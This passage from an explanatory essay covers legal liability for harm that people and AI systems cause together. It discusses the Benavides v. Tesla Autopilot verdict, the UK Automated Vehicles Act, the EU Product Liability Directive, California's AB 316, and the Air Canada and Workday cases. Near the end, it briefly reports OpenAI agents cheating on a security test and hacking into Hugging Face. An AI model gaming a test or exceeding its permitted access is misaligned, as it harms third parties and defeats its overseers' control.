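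Robodebt raised a different problem, because the government already held the evidence. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but an official misled him and the scheme continued for two more years. The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman and stronger powers to obtain information. The NACC later used documents obtained under statutory notices, and its *Monthly update March 2026* (2026) reports more than 40 witnesses.

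Such powers can make punishment harder. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Executive Summary* explains that key admissions from its investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. Without them, there was not enough evidence to prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt, so the NACC did not refer either official for prosecution.

Evidence can also be deleted before anyone knows it matters. Rejected job applicants might take a year to notice a pattern of discrimination. The AI Act requires the employer to keep logs for only six months, so unless another law requires longer storage, the employer could have lawfully deleted them by then. Banks must keep their logs under the record-keeping rules for financial services, so a rejected borrower may have a better chance of finding out what the model recommended.

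## Who is liable after harm

People who have suffered harm may need those logs to win compensation. Rules on human review tell an organisation what to do before a decision, whereas rules on liability determine who pays, or who faces a criminal charge, once something has gone wrong. Courts and legislatures have tried at least four approaches to harm that a person and a machine cause together:

| Approach | Example | Does anyone have to separate the human's part from the machine's? | Who pays the victim | Position in December 2026 |
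|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the fault | *Benavides v. Tesla*, Florida | Yes, by percentage | Each party pays its own share | On appeal |
| Move fault from driver to company | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Only by time: who was driving at that moment? | Usually the vehicle's insurer | Main parts due in the second half of 2027 |
| Make defects easier to prove | EU Product Liability Directive | Not when a bystander sues the manufacturer | The manufacturer | Covers products sold after 8 December 2026 |
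| Treat the machine's act as the organisation's | California's AB 316 and several court rulings | Not to defeat the excuse that the AI acted alone | The organisation that supplied or used the AI | AB 316 in force since January 2026 |

### Dividing the fault by percentage

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault for one harm. In Florida, each party then generally pays only its own percentage of the damages. A jury in Miami applied this rule in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

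On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. The system limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly hurt. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, so only Tesla was on trial, but the jury could still assign part of the fault to him.

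Much of the evidence against McGee came from his own statements. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew that the car would not stop for stop signs and that stopping was his job.

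The evidence against Tesla concerned what it had let McGee do. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the system locked him out for inattention. He often got round a strikeout by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. On the night of the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but sounded no warning about them and did not brake.

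The plaintiffs' main complaints about the design were that Tesla didn't restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and did too little to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). They also argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked.

Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided this crash. More than 70 models offered driver assistance at the time, and it said only one, a Cadillac, restricted which roads drivers could use it on. The software that detected the SUV was collecting data for future features and was not connected to the brakes. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator. This is one side's brief, but the comparison with other cars matters because Florida juries must consider what was technically possible when a company made the product.

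The design claim was one of strict liability, so the plaintiffs had to show that the design was defective and helped to cause the crash, but not that Tesla's engineers were careless. In practice the difference can be small. One of Florida's tests for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and a jury will decide that on much the same evidence it would use to decide whether the engineers took care.

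The hardest question was whether McGee would have crashed without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, believed that he had counted on the car to make up for his inattention. But she conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have stayed off his phone in a car without Autopilot. Tesla concluded that he alone caused the crash.

A better argument for the plaintiffs is that Autopilot let McGee look down for longer. Someone who stops steering an ordinary car soon drifts out of the lane, which gives him a reason to look up, and Autopilot removed that reason. This is also a guess about what McGee would have done without Autopilot, but it doesn't depend on believing that he would have ignored his phone.

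The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla:

| | Angulo | Benavides's family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the losses | $70 million | $59 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $23.10 million | $19.47 million | $42.57 million |
| McGee's 67% | $46.90 million | $39.53 million | $86.43 million |

The plaintiffs can't collect McGee's share from Tesla. If he settled for less than $86.43 million, they bear the difference themselves.

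The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. That brought its bill to $242.57 million, almost twice the value of all the losses. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and points out that the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. But a company that knowingly sold a dangerous system to thousands of people might deserve a large penalty even if each driver who crashed was mostly to blame.

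The size of the punitive award also depends on how fault is divided. Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla argues that only its share of the compensatory damages counts, which would put the cap at about $128 million, below the punitive award. Counting the full $129 million would raise the cap to $387 million, well above the award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the award to $42.57 million, and that a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in a very similar Autopilot case earlier in 2025.

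Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed the appeal in July and asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial (Electrek, 2026).

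Comparative fault deals well with one of Elish's complaints, because a jury can blame an inattentive driver without excusing the company that relied on his attention. But nobody knows how to calculate the percentages it requires. The jurors did not have to explain how they reached 33%, and another jury could have chosen 10% or 50% on the same evidence. An earlier jury cleared Tesla completely in a fatal crash where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver's own side brought that case, whereas Benavides and Angulo were bystanders.

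The approach also misses harms that are too small to justify a lawsuit. The Benavides case took more than four years to reach a verdict and needed several expert witnesses. Few lawyers would take on that work for a dented car or a few hundred dollars.

### Protecting the person in the driving seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not divide responsibility by percentage for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. While it drives itself, the person in the driving seat is its "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), that person commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light.

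According to the law firm SHMA, each authorised vehicle must have a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle drives badly, regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. But the company does not simply take on a driver's criminal liability. An authorised car could kill someone without anyone being guilty of dangerous driving, even if its software drove in a way that would send a human driver to prison. This would be a retribution gap in Danaher's sense, and Parliament created it deliberately.

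The user-in-charge must be ready to take over. When the car needs her, it issues a transition demand, which PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from a British road safety charity, defines as a timed demand to assume control. Suppose the car gives her ten seconds:

- If it runs a red light after eight seconds, she is still protected.
- If it runs one after twelve seconds and she has done nothing, she normally loses her protection, and the law treats her as the driver.
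- If she takes the wheel after six seconds and hits a cyclist because of where the car had already put itself, she is protected as long as she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would.

In the second case, she still keeps her protection if the offence happened because the car broke a particular requirement of its authorisation about these handovers.

Other exceptions cover things she controls. She is still liable for unpaid tolls, for leaving the car parked illegally, and for driving offences if she knows that someone has tampered with the equipment so that the car will drive itself where it shouldn't. The immunity also doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk or having no licence. The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle that is in an obviously dangerous state, with a maximum sentence of life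 imprisonment if someone dies as a result.

Under these rules, responsibility depends on who was driving at a particular moment rather than on how much the driver contributed. That is much easier to determine if the car keeps accurate records. But the driver has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, and the company responsible for the car may hold the data she needs. That company would also have an interest in showing that the car asked her to take over in time.

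A different statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find out whether the software was defective. Motorists would share much of the cost through their premiums, an arrangement similar to the compulsory insurance Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed.

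The Act's biggest limitation is that it doesn't cover drivers who are supposed to watch the road. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee would have been fully liable as the driver in Britain too. The Act also wouldn't have protected Uber's safety driver in Tempe, whose job was to monitor a test car. Parliament dealt with cases in which control clearly passes from person to machine, but left the harder cases, in which both are driving at once, to ordinary law.

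The Act protects almost nobody yet, because its rules on users-in-charge did not take effect when it became law in May 2024. The government has said it aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### Making defects easier to prove

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates a system of strict liability that dates from 1985. Manufacturers must compensate anyone injured by their defective products, even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect. The new directive makes clear that software is a product. EU countries must put the rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that reach the market from that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

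Under the directive, unlike Florida law, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. If a crash like the one in Key Largo happened in France with a car sold in 2027, and a court found the car defective, the manufacturer would owe the bystanders compensation for all their losses. It could then try to recover some of the money from the driver under French law. With the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would have owed $129 million in compensation instead of $42.57 million, although the directive provides for no punitive damages.

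A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. So if the driver himself were injured and sued, the court would still have to compare his contribution to the harm with the car's.

Victims of complex software often can't show what went wrong inside it, so the directive helps them with evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

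- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If a case remains too difficult to prove even after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

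The Tesla case shows why disclosure matters. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that in October 2025, after the verdict, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Under the EU rules, withholding such data could lead a court to presume that the car was defective, which would make secrecy much riskier for a manufacturer. The second presumption could also strengthen the AI Act's human oversight duties. If a patient was hurt because doctors could not effectively oversee a medical device, a court might presume that the device was defective.

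The presumptions do not settle what counts as "defective". In a case described by Lang and colleagues, a radiologist deferred to software that was more accurate than he was and missed a malignant tumour. The patient's family could not prove a defect merely by showing that the software was wrong once, because nobody is entitled to expect a diagnostic tool that never makes mistakes. Without proof of a defect, the software company might owe the family nothing, even though it could not reduce its liability by blaming the radiologist.

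Manufacturers also have a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. They escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The victim then bears the loss, unless her country has excluded the defence. But the relevant period includes any time the manufacturer still controls the product, for example because it can update it, so a company that can still update its software can't rely only on what engineers knew at launch. It also can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if its own update caused the defect, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety.

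The directive is almost useless to the bank's rejected applicants because it doesn't cover wrongly refused loans, just as it doesn't cover discriminatory hiring decisions. It covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and the loss of personal data.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped in such cases. It covered claims based on fault, including claims about discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. In its plans for 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Some governments and companies thought the AI Act and the new product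 rules were enough, and the Commission was also trying to simplify regulation. Applicants who suffer discrimination can still sue under national law, but they don't get the help with evidence that an injured motorist would.

### Treating the machine's act as the organisation's

An employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Some courts and legislators now treat AI systems in a similar way, and don't let an organisation avoid responsibility for a harmful act by saying that the machine did it.

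Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This puts into law List's view that companies shouldn't escape liability by saying that "the algorithm did it".

AB 316 has a limited effect because it creates no new grounds to sue and leaves other defenses available. A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. The foreseeability argument is close to the one Matthias made, so AB 316 closes his responsibility gap only for defendants whose sole defense is the machine's autonomy.

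A defendant can still blame the human operator. If the bank in the earlier example were in California, it could not argue in court that the model had discriminated on its own, but it could argue that the loan officer should have noticed. This defense would help the vendor more than the bank, because the bank would normally have to pay for its own employee's mistake. The two companies could also blame each other, and a jury might then have to divide the fault by percentage.

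Courts had already rejected similar excuses without a special law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot wrongly said that the passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The security expert Bruce Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

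Air Canada had also pointed out that the correct rules were on another page of its site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was reliable and another wasn't. In June 2026, a Munich court rejected a comparable argument from Google, which had said that users can check its AI search summaries for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court held that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and that Google is liable for them.

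Both companies tried unsuccessfully to make users responsible for checking a chatbot's answers. Bainbridge thought it impossible for a person to check a machine that usually knows more than they do. Neither decision settles the matter everywhere. The tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, and Schneier writes of what will follow "if the German ruling holds".

In July 2024, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* let job applicants argue that Workday, a software vendor, was the employers' agent. This extends the idea of liability from the organisation that uses a system to the one that supplies it. Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his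 age discrimination claim.

Under the agency theory, a court must still examine what the software and the employer each did. A spreadsheet vendor isn't the employer's agent when the employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants, because the employer sets the criteria. Workday is an agent only if its tools did part of the employer's job of choosing applicants. The case against a vendor is weaker when a human makes more of the decision.

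When the AI system's act counts as the organisation's, the organisation bears the loss. It is usually better able to afford the loss and to prevent it from happening again. Schneier argues that any other rule would reward companies for replacing people with software, since a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes but not for a machine's. His estimate that Google's summaries could contain 16,000 errors a second is too high, because it assumes a 10% error rate and a summary with every search, but even a small fraction of that number would be a strong reason to improve the system.

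Most of those errors will never lead to a claim. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender, an error that is serious and easy to trace to one sentence. Someone who loses an afternoon because a summary gave the wrong opening hours won't sue. The approach also gives victims no more rights than they would have had against a human. If a bank employee could lawfully refuse a loan for a foolish reason, the bank's model can lawfully do the same.

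### When there is no organisation to sue

All four approaches depend on finding a person, a company or an insurer that can pay. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes an attempt by three Harvard scholars to sort AI systems by whether that is possible. They borrow their categories from medieval English animal law:

| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
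|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

Jordi Weinstock worries about a person who gives an agent a task that it then divides among thousands of other agents. It would be hard to work out which of them caused the harm, but many lawsuits wouldn't require it. If all the agents belonged to one company, a court could treat their acts as the company's, just as it needn't know which of a firm's employees left a gate open. The problem is more serious when the agents belong to many companies, or when nobody controls them any longer.

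One of Farrar's examples doesn't really fit the last category. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents surprised their creators, but it is clear who created and ran them. If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents had acted autonomously. OpenAI would have a better defence in arguing that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but that defence becomes less convincing after each such incident.

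It is harder to hold anyone liable for harm from a free model, because the EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the software into a product it sells can still be liable, but if a volunteer's free model injures someone directly, there may be no manufacturer to compensate them. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover from anyone, preferably without using public money. Such a fund could pay victims without finding who was at fault or dividing the blame, but someone would have to decide who contributes to it.

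A fund can't satisfy people who want somebody punished. Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, reports that planned reforms in Australia could let prosecutors charge AI companies when their systems cause serious harm, even if no human intended it. The lawyer Avinash Singh says that no Australian offence now covers harm by AI without human intent or negligence, and that the reforms would create one for "failure to prevent" harm.

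That proposal faces a version of the dilemma Kiener posed for commanders who accept blame in advance. If a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions, some serious harms will lead to no conviction. If it can't, the law will sometimes punish a company that did everything it should have. Punishing a blameless company is easier to accept than punishing a blameless person, because a company can't go to prison and may have profited from the risk. But its employees and shareholders would still bear part of the punishment.
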